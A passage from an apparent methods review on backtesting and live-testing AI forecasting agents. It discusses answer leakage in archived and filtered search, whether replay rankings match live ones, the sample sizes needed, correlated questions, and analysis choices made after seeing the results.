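The choice of questions can leak information too. Apart from questions whose answer follows from the fact that they have resolved, the main risk comes from writing questions from old news, which rarely mentions things that didn't happen. One dataset includes a question about whether a body would be found in a rubbish bin on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are overly specific in this way, though they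 call this subjective. They also found that simple classifiers could answer more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly by using shortcuts in the wording.

The opposite gap is harder to notice. If a company closes in early 2025, articles about it become rare, so someone writing questions from news is unlikely to ask about its revenue for autumn 2025. The question would have been reasonable in 2024, and the correct answer would have been zero.

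Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, describe a third kind of selection in *Hindcast* (2026), which replays prediction markets against an archive of Reddit posts. According to Wang and colleagues, *Hindcast* keeps only markets where the earlier posts strongly supported the side that later won. This leaves few cases where the public evidence was misleading, so any model that follows the posts will score well.

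For their own benchmark, Wang and colleagues had an agent look for pending events in calendars and news from before the forecast date. For regular releases, a fixed rule sets the threshold from earlier figures, so it can't be chosen in hindsight to favour either answer. For example, one question is whether UK growth in the second quarter of 2026 would exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some questions in the benchmark's first release came from a process in which the outcomes were visible.

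### Asking a second model to remove leaks

A language model can read each page and remove those that contain later information. *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) does this for a benchmark on shares, commodities, electricity, weather and prediction markets. One agent searches for relevant events. Two others, based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, independently check whether each event is real and when it became public. *LEAF* keeps an event only if these two agree on both points.

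Tan and colleagues asked 47 specialists to check 500 cases. The two checkers reduced the number of cases containing later information from 43 (8.6%) to eight (1.6%), and five of those eight were wrong by only one day. However, 19% of the dates were still either too early or too late.

Small error rates add up when a forecast draws on many events. If 1.6% of events leak and a forecast uses 50 of them, the chance of at least one leak is

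1 − 0.984⁵⁰ ≈ 0.55

Without the one-day errors, the figure is about 26%. The calculation assumes that leaks are independent, but most occurred in the electricity data. A leaked event also doesn't always help to predict the outcome. Even so, a low leak rate per item gives less protection than it might seem to.

Tan and colleagues also report that the checkers discarded no valid events. That is surprising, because the checkers discarded between 24% and 73% of all events, depending on the subject.

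Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, check the model's reasoning as well as its sources. Their system, TimeSPEC, works as follows:

1. The model searches with a date limit and writes a draft forecast with its reasons.
2. A supervisor splits the reasons into single claims and looks up when each one became public.
3. If any claim came too late, the model searches again and writes a new draft, which the supervisor also checks.
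4. The model makes its final forecast from the question and the approved claims only.

To measure leakage, they estimate how much each claim moves the forecast by adding it to different combinations of the other claims. The leakage rate is then the leaked claims' share of the total influence:

leakage = Σ |φᵢ| · ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

Here φᵢ is the influence of claim i, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the claim became public too late and 0 otherwise. Suppose three claims have influences of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, and only the first leaked. The leakage rate is 0.30/0.50, or 60%, although only one claim in three leaked.

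The most informative results come from 827 questions that resolved after the training cutoffs of all three models tested. Without search, the leakage rate was at most 0.6%. With date-limited search, it rose to 16.7–18.5%. The models can't have remembered those outcomes, so the leaks came from the search results. TimeSPEC cut the rate to 2.7–4.2%.

Unchecked information can still enter the forecast at TimeSPEC's last step, although Zhang and colleagues say that step keeps out everything the supervisor hasn't checked. The same kind of model writes the final forecast, and telling it to use only the approved claims doesn't erase what it learned in training. The supervisor can also check only what the model writes down. TimeSPEC changes how the model researches and answers, so the score measures the model and its supervisor together.

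Agentic Time Machine, which Chai and colleagues built, filters what an agent's tools return without changing the agent's method. The agent searches the current web. Before it sees anything, one model checks the titles and extracts, and another checks the text of any page the agent opens. The filter removes whatever reveals the answer or has a date after the cutoff. On 61 resolved questions, it lowered the scores of five agents by 25 to 37 points out of 100. One question was about the highest price of Apple's shares on 23 January 2026. Without the filter, an agent gave the exact figure in all three attempts, because financial websites keep adding new prices to pages with old dates. With the filter, it was off by $1.49 to $2.99.

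Chai and colleagues also checked the filter's decisions by hand. The filter caught 24 of 26 leaking search results and all 41 leaking pages, but 14 of the 55 pages it blocked were harmless. The researchers prefer blocking a harmless page to missing a leak, because an agent that sees a leak is no longer forecasting, while one that loses a legitimate page can usually find another.

That argument is weaker because the filter has access to the answer. It blocked a *Variety* article that correctly predicted, two days before the announcement, an Oscar nomination for the film *Bugonia*. The article was blocked because its prediction turned out to be right. The agent found other forecasts in this case, but a filter that is more likely to block correct predictions than wrong ones changes the balance of the evidence. The agent also sees an "access restricted" message when the filter blocks a page.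 If the filter keeps blocking pages about one candidate, a clever agent could in principle work out who won.

Filters can also make a forecaster look better than it is. Paleka and colleagues consider an article that pointed to the wrong outcome until the newspaper updated it with the right one. A live forecaster would have read the original version. In the backtest, the filter removes the article, so the model never sees evidence that might have misled it.

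Wang and colleagues avoid the first problem by hiding both the question and the answer from the reviewer, which decides only whether the text was public before the forecast date. It withheld 16% of about 303,000 pages. To check the lower-effort setting they used, they had the reviewer look at 3,087 pages again with more effort. The two reviews agreed on 95.7% of them, and in 14 cases the first review had let through a page that the second judged to contain later information. This comparison wouldn't reveal mistakes that both reviews made.

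### Stored pages and replayed news

A frozen snapshot, a stored copy of web pages as they stood at a known time, avoids most of these judgements. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives agents a large store of pages for each question. While a question is still open, research agents collect as much as they can about it. According to FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs*, this typically yields 10,000 to 20,000 web addresses per question, mostly news but also official filings, data and analysts' reports. FutureSearch saves the text of the pages. Later, another agent gets the question, a pretend date and a search tool that can reach only those pages.

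*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the second edition, which has 1,417 of the automatically written questions from October 2025 that Bosse and colleagues had used earlier. Because the test is repeatable, it could be run both with and without search. When agents did their own research, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.131 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.143 (lower is better). When both received the same research summaries and couldn't search, Gemini did better, scoring 0.141 to Claude's 0.153. Claude's lead in the first test therefore seems to have come from better research rather than better judgement. A single live run can't separate the two, because every model finds its own evidence.

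The stored pages have gaps, though nobody knows how much they affect the results. Liptay and colleagues ran Claude eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On 89 of them, it never gave the correct outcome a probability above 50%. The researchers can't tell in each case whether a crucial page was missing, the question was too hard, or something unlikely happened. Missing pages may also put some models at a disadvantage, because a model that searches in unusual places is more likely to request a page that nobody saved.

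The other weakness is ranking. El Lahib and colleagues explain that the benchmark's search tool sends each query to today's Google and then drops every page that isn't in the store. The old text still appears in today's order, so the "wuhan" problem remains. The same query can also return different results from one run to the next.

Replaying a news archive solves the ranking problem if the search method uses only the archive. Wang and colleagues store about 20 million news pages that a crawler saved before 1 July 2026, along with old versions of Wikipedia articles. Their search tool ranks pages by matching words and calculates how rare each word is from the stored pages alone, so a word that became common in the news later doesn't change the ranking.

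Such an archive can reveal later news, depending on which date it uses for each article. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replays 18.8 million articles from the same source, but it uses the publication or modification date given on the page and falls back on the crawler's date only if there is none. Suppose an article appears on 1 March, the newspaper adds an election result on 10 March without changing the date, and the crawler saves the page on 12 March. Under this rule, a forecaster with a pretend date of 5 March would see the result. Wang and colleagues instead use the crawler's date, which would hide the article until 12 March. This withholds some legitimate news but guarantees that the text existed by the pretend date. *Hindcast* is less affected because its archive saved Reddit posts when people wrote them, and later edits don't change the stored copy.

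The test must also prevent the agent from getting around the archive. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays the news of early 2026 day by day, lets agents run programs, so it disables web search and download commands and blocks access to folders with articles from later dates.

News archives miss other kinds of sources. Wang and colleagues tested eight models with the archive, with screened web search and with both. The archive alone gave about four-fifths of the improvement that both gave together. Web search alone did slightly better than the archive for all eight models, by 0.3 to 1.5 points on the Brier Index. Wang and colleagues take the small difference as a sign that the reviewer let little later information through. The web helped most with technology, health and culture, where the best sources are often company and regulator websites. This supports the explanation that web search did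 better because it found sources the archive lacks. But companies and regulators also update their websites constantly, so a few missed leaks would produce the same pattern.

Tao and colleagues store less but reproduce it more exactly. Every two days they had a model write new queries, sent these to four search services and saved the results as returned, so both the text and the selection of results are genuine. They collected an average of 374 different web addresses per question, compared with about 10,100 pages per question in the second edition of Bench to the Future. A later model can get results only for the queries sent at the time, so the store is a good test of how models read evidence but a poor one of how they search for it.

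No storage method can stop a newer model from recalling outcomes that were in its training data. Liptay and colleagues noticed signs of this in Claude Opus 4.7, whose training ended after their questions had resolved. A stored test therefore goes out of date and needs new questions. FutureSearch is already on the third edition of its test. Its article gives a total of 1,907 questions, but the results page from FutureSearch (2026) gives 2,386. The results page has more yes-or-no questions but fewer numeric ones, so its set isn't the old one with additions. Anyone who compares scores has to check that they come from the same version.

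### Do replayed results match live ones?

A replay is most useful if it ranks systems as a live test would. Wildman and colleagues describe their results as comparable to those from forecasts made with internet access while the questions were still open. FutureSearch also says that the replay rankings track live ones. Its agent leads its own benchmark and, when the article appeared, was also first of 163 bots in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament. That is encouraging, but one system's results are little evidence that the others would finish in the same order. The company warns that a team can tune a system too closely to a benchmark it uses every day, and it treats live tournaments as the final test.

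Chai and colleagues compared scores under their filter with live scores from one week in May 2026 on FutureX, a benchmark that releases new questions every week, and found a correlation of 0.92. The calculation uses 11 points, but these are repeated runs of only five methods, and all runs of a method share one live score. With five independent points, a correlation of 0.92 would have a 95% interval from about 0.20 to 0.99. Four of the five methods also use the same model, GPT-5.4, so the result provides very little evidence about whether the replay ranks different models correctly.

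One live week isn't a very stable standard either. Over four consecutive weeks, Chai and colleagues' system came fourth, second, first and sixth.

A high correlation wouldn't prove that a replay is free of leaks. An agent that searches well finds more legitimate evidence in a live test and more leaked answers in a leaky replay, so it could come first in both. The replay would then rank the agents correctly but give them all scores that are too good. That may be acceptable to a developer choosing between two prompts, but not to someone who wants to know whether a model forecasts as well as people do.

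The level matters when comparing models with prediction markets. On 54 questions linked to Polymarket, the leading agents in Wang and colleagues' backtest did about as well as the market. All the models in Tao and colleagues' test, which used search results recorded live, did worse than the market. Leaks could explain the difference, but so could the choice of models and questions, or the ability of Wang and colleagues' agents to write their own queries.

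### What to save while the test is live

The records that prove when a model made a forecast aren't enough to repeat the test, because they cover only what that model read. Another model might have opened the fourth search result instead of the first. For a useful replay, a live study also needs to save:

- every list of search results in its original order, including the results that the model ignored
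- the full text of all the listed pages, with the time of capture
- the results of extra queries that don't depend on the models in the test
- a new capture each time the models answer the same question again
- market prices and other published forecasts, in a separate file so that a later test can show or hide them

Tao and colleagues offer a good pattern for the extra queries. At each capture, a planning model writes up to four queries to find the rule and source that will settle the question, the latest news, how often similar events happen, and reasons the likely outcome might not occur. If a service's results don't cover one of these, the planner sends that service up to two more queries.

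Using several search services is worthwhile because their results differ. About four in five of the recorded web addresses came from only one of the four services. Switching services changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's score by up to 0.043, mostly because its score with Serper was low. By comparison, the best and worst of the four models differed by 0.027 when they used the same service. A study that saves results from one service can't show how a model would have done with another.

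Repeated captures matter for the same reason. Two days after the first capture, 71% of the web addresses for a question were new, and more than 40% were new at every later capture.

Before using the store to test a new model, the researcher should run the original model on it and compare the answers with that model's live forecasts. If the original model is no longer available, an open-weight model that took part in the live test can be used instead. A large change in the model's average score would mean that the replay differs materially from the live test. The researcher should also count how often each new model requests a page or search that isn't in the store. If this happens on 5% of one model's requests and 30% of another's, the second model may score lower only because of the missing material.

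## How much a live score says about forecasting skill

A live test's score is partly luck, even when its timing and records are perfect. The amount of luck depends on the number of questions, how closely their outcomes are related, and what choices the researcher makes after seeing the results.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions. The researcher subtracts one Brier score from the other on each question and averages the differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of independent questions needed to detect a true average difference of δ. In its simplest form it is

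n = (z₁ + z₂)² · s² / δ²

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two scores. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real difference 80% of the time, z₂ is 0.84. With a difference of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.15, this gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.02² ≈ 441

Detecting half that difference takes four times as many questions, or about 1,760.

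A standard deviation of 0.15 is realistic. If one forecaster says 50% and the other 65%, the second scores better by 0.1275 when the event happens and worse by 0.1725 when it doesn't. For an event with even odds, the standard deviation of that difference is 0.15. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use the same value but arrive at 348 questions because they test only whether a model is better than the market, not whether it is worse.

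They also calculate that an advantage of 0.01 takes 1,392 questions to detect. That number is probably too high, because they assume that the model still disagrees with the market by 15 points. A forecaster who is exactly right and disagrees by 10 points has an expected advantage of 0.10², or 0.01. Its score is also less noisy, so about 600 questions would be enough. But real advantages may be smaller than 0.01. In their simulation, three artificial agents had noisy access to the true probabilities and beat the market by only 0.003 to 0.005. None of these advantages was statistically significant after 350 predictions, and the best agent would have needed roughly 1,500.

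These numbers would be much higher if the forecasters answered different questions. GPT-5.5's Brier score at the World Cup had a wide 95% interval, from 0.454 to 0.584, mostly because some matches are much harder to predict than others. Schröder and colleagues estimated the effect of search by comparing forecasts of the same matches, which gave an interval only 0.036 wide.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a common misuse of sample-size calculators that gives half the number of questions a paired test needs. In its example, two models answer 65% and 60% of questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.30 between their results. A test needs 1,028 questions to tell them apart, but the misused calculator gives about 514.

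Asking each question several times helps only up to a point, because it averages out the model's own randomness but doesn't add more events to forecast. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, asking each one ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Unlimited repetition would reduce it only to about 6.6.

### 1,423 bets on one number

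The formula counts independent questions. If n results all have a correlation of r with each other, their average is only as precise as the average of a smaller number of independent results:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Zhao and colleagues simulated 1,423 hourly bets by GPT-5 on a single GDP release and present the total return as more than a single outcome. If the results of the bets have a correlation of 0.9, the effective sample size is

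1,423 / (1 + 1,422 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1

The correlation of 0.9 is an assumption, but all bets on the same range of GDP growth win or lose together. However many bets the researchers add, the effective number can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, so even at 0.5 the bets would be equivalent to only two independent ones. Hourly bets are useful for studying how a model's estimate changes, but they barely help to separate skill from luck. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers few releases, but their claim that the hourly estimates partly make up for this seems too generous.

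Measured correlations between repeats vary widely. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports a test of language models on 36 code-editing tasks, each repeated 13 times. The correlation between repeats ranged from about 0.12 to 0.95, depending on the model and the measure. At the lowest correlation, 13 repeats were worth 5.4 independent results, and at the highest they were worth 1.05.

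Even a tiny correlation between forecast errors can greatly reduce the information in a large sample. Koijen and Levy point out that US companies make over 2,000 earnings announcements per quarter, so a live test can gain statistical power quickly. But if the models' errors had an average correlation of just 0.01, 2,000 announcements would provide only as much information as about 95 independent ones. Koijen and Levy reduce this problem by evaluating abnormal returns, which exclude general market movements. A surprise that hits every software company in the same week would still affect many results.

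Adding more models hardly helps either. The World Cup forecasts of different models had an average correlation of 0.943, and averaging all seven forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 over the typical model.

Chen and Pu collected almost 156,000 stock scores but calculated their t-statistic from 158 daily portfolio returns. That is the right choice, because shares tend to rise and fall together.

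### Choosing the analysis in hindsight

Timestamped predictions can't be changed later, but researchers can still choose how to analyze them. Each answer in Chen and Pu's test contains 40 items, including scores for six periods, price targets and earnings forecasts. Researchers have to decide which item to use, how many stocks to buy, how long to hold them and when to end the test. If they decide after seeing the returns, they can pick the choices that happened to give a good result, even when the predictions are genuine.

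Chen and Pu report results for four portfolio sizes and four periods. These are the t-statistics from the text of their draft:

| Stocks bought, using one-day scores | t | Period of the score, buying 20 stocks | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.21 | Day | 2.46 |
| 20 | 2.46 | Week | 2.32 |
| 50 | 2.34 | Month | 2.20 |
| 100 | 2.00 | Quarter | 1.30 |

The headline result, which uses 20 stocks and one-day scores, has the highest value in both columns. The regression tables in the draft give higher values, but the same combination still comes first. Chen and Pu describe no analysis plan from before the test, so readers can't tell whether they chose this combination after seeing the results. They may not have, since 20 is an ordinary choice for the number of stocks and the test ran daily.

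A t-statistic of 2.46 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.014. The simplest correction for multiple comparisons multiplies this by 16, the number of combinations of size and period, which gives 0.22. This correction is too harsh because the portfolios overlap heavily, so the fair value lies between 0.014 and 0.22.

A stricter rule of thumb in finance comes from Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), who argued that a new pattern in historical returns should have a t-statistic above 3, not 2, because so many people had searched the same data. Neither 2.46 nor the 2.96 in the regression tables meets that standard. Nobody could search these nine months of returns before they happened, which is a good argument against applying the standard to a live test with a single analysis fixed in advance. The argument is weaker when there were many analyses to choose from.

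Chen and Pu's robustness checks show that their result doesn't depend on one lucky setting. The t-statistic is at least 2 for all four portfolio sizes and for three of the four periods. In the regression tables, the headline result stays between 2.54 and 3.01 whether they adjust for no risk factors, one or as many as six. Trading costs are also small. The average gap between buying and selling prices is 0.016%, compared with a daily alpha of 0.184%. But every check uses the same nine months and many of the same shares, and the one-day and one-week scores have a correlation of 0.97. If the model got lucky in those months, most of the checks would look good too.

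Researchers also choose the end date. If a researcher tests a model with no skill at the 5% level on ten evenly spaced dates and stops as soon as the result is significant, the chance of a false positive is about 19%. Chen and Pu keep updating their results, so they could avoid this problem by announcing a final date. If the alpha continued at the same rate, a t-statistic of 2.46 after 158 trading days would reach 3 after about 235, less than four months later. Testing the same rule on those new months would be much more convincing than checking the old ones again.

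The choice of metric can also change the winner. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. The first is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 1% of the events given a 1% chance happen. The second is less well calibrated but more useful, and has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099). In World Cup forecasts, Gemini had the best Brier score, while GPT-5.5 came first under a points system for predicted scorelines.

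Researchers can also report only the most striking comparison. No difference between the World Cup models was significant, but GPT-5.5's lead over Mistral came close, with a p-value of 0.055 after correction for all 21 comparisons. Someone who reported only that pair could have given a p-value of about 0.003. *evalci* (2026) describes software that guards against this by comparing every pair of models and correcting for all the comparisons.

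### Nine months of one market

Chen and Pu convert their daily alpha to about 46% a year. The t-statistic implies a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 83%. This interval doesn't account for changes in the market, because it covers only random variation between days like those in the sample.

The Russell 1000 rose 26% during the test. The model's top 20 included Broadcom on 63% of days, Nvidia on 61% and Microsoft on 54%, and the largest companies had the most weight in the portfolio. The regression adjusts for a preference for fast-growing companies but not for particular industries. Part of the alpha could therefore come from a single bet on chip makers and other companies that benefit from AI, repeated daily for nine months. Chen and Pu could test this by removing the most frequent picks or comparing the portfolio with an index of similar companies. They point out that the gains built up steadily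 rather than in a few large jumps, and they advise caution about projecting results from such a short period.

A single news cycle can have the same effect. Fuel prices dominated the inflation figures in spring 2026, so a model that misjudged fuel prices could do badly on several related indicators. A single tournament is also a narrow test. At the World Cup, Gemini's latest forecasts with search scored 0.497, almost the same as the bookmakers' closing odds at 0.498. That is impressive, but 104 matches are too few to show whether the model would match the bookmakers over several seasons. It may also have read their odds.

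Longer tests have a different problem, because developers keep replacing their models. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recommend at least 20 rounds of seven questions before ranking agents, and at least 50 before claiming an advantage smaller than 0.02. At one round a week, 50 rounds take almost a year, and by then few people may still use the tested model. A company could instead test a fixed procedure, such as always using a developer's newest model, but it would need results from several generations of models to know whether the procedure works reliably.

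### Winning by being bold

A ranking can reward forecasters for taking a big gamble. Paleka and colleagues give an example in which a hidden coin toss decides whether all the coins in a contest land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. One forecaster always gives heads a probability of 2/3, another always says 1/3, and a third honestly says 1/2. They use a logarithmic score, but the expected Brier scores lead to the same ranking:

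| Forecast for heads | If heads are more common | If tails are more common | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but almost never comes first in a long contest. Adding more tosses doesn't help, because they all depend on the same hidden coin.

The result of a presidential election can affect the answers to hundreds of questions about the following year's politics and economy. A forecaster who treats one candidate's victory as certain will do very well if that candidate wins. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning. Paleka and colleagues doubt that current models are consistent enough to do this deliberately. But if many models with different biases enter a contest, the one whose bias happens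 to match events will probably come first, and its score will overstate its ability.

The best protection is to repeat the test over periods that don't share the same hidden event. In the coin example, a bold forecaster has a 50% chance of beating the honest one in a single period. To win over ten periods, the bold forecaster has to guess the hidden coin correctly at least eight times, which has about a 5% chance of happening. The number of entrants matters too, because if 30 bold forecasters guessed independently, at least one would probably still succeed. Paleka and colleagues add that the forecasts must also come from different dates. Forecasts all made before the same election aren't independent, even if the questions are spread over several later years.

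Financial researchers often adjust returns for risk, as Chen and Pu do with a Sharpe ratio of 2.43. This adjustment penalises a portfolio whose value fluctuates a lot, but it can't account for a risky bet that hasn't lost money yet.

### When other people use the predictions

A real advantage can also disappear once people act on it. Koijen and Levy call this reflexivity and warn that the value of information or technology is likely to change.

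Suppose a model correctly identifies a share that would open at 100 and rise to 100.50 by the next morning. An investor who buys at the open gains 0.5%. If many investors get the same tip overnight, their orders might push the opening price to 100.40, and the gain falls to 0.1%. The model's assessment of the company is just as good as before, but its score is much worse. The opposite can happen while a model is becoming popular. If its users buy after the market opens, they push the price up and make the prediction look better than it was.

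Anyone could have asked the chat website in Chen and Pu's test about the same shares. If models agree about shares as much as they did about football, investors who use different models will often make the same trades. Chen and Pu cite McLean and Pontiff (2016), who found that patterns in share returns became much weaker after researchers published them. The low trading costs in Chen and Pu's test show that a small investor could have followed the strategy, but not how much money could follow it before prices moved.

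Rules that a model has learned can become outdated in the same way. The rulebook in Koijen and Levy's test gives a low score to unprofitable companies whose revenue grows by more than 30% but whose losses don't shrink. If enough traders learn to expect the share price to fall in such cases, they may sell before the announcement, and the reaction afterwards will be different.

This problem arises mostly in markets. A forecast won't change the weather and will rarely affect a football match. On prediction markets, a model's Brier score could stay the same while its advantage over the market disappears because traders have started using its forecasts. A live score that measures an advantage over people therefore goes out of date sooner than one that measures accuracy alone.

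### Planning for stronger evidence

Researchers can deal with many of these problems by registering one main comparison, one metric and an end date before the test. They can still run other analyses later, as long as they label them as exploratory.

A test needs more questions when some of them are related. Suppose a researcher wants the equivalent of 440 independent questions but expects the questions to come in groups of five about the same event, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group. They would then need 440 × (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 968 questions, or about 194 separate events. This calculation assumes zero correlation between groups. Choosing events from unrelated fields, countries and weeks lowers that correlation. All models should answer the same questions at the same time so that the researcher can compare their scores on each question.

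*Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) describes a small live test that follows much of this advice. The task was to predict which brands language models would mention in their answers. In each of four rounds, the main forecasting method met a condition the team had set in advance, which was to beat three simple alternatives on both the Brier score and a logarithmic score, with all 162 answers complete.

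To estimate the uncertainty, the team repeatedly drew random samples from nine families of questions, keeping translations and repeated answers in the same family together. This avoids counting near-copies as independent evidence, but nine families are too few for precise intervals. The team named its main method before each round, so it couldn't choose one in hindsight. But the method changed between some rounds, so the four successes aren't four tests of the same method. Testing whether one method keeps working would require leaving it unchanged for several rounds.
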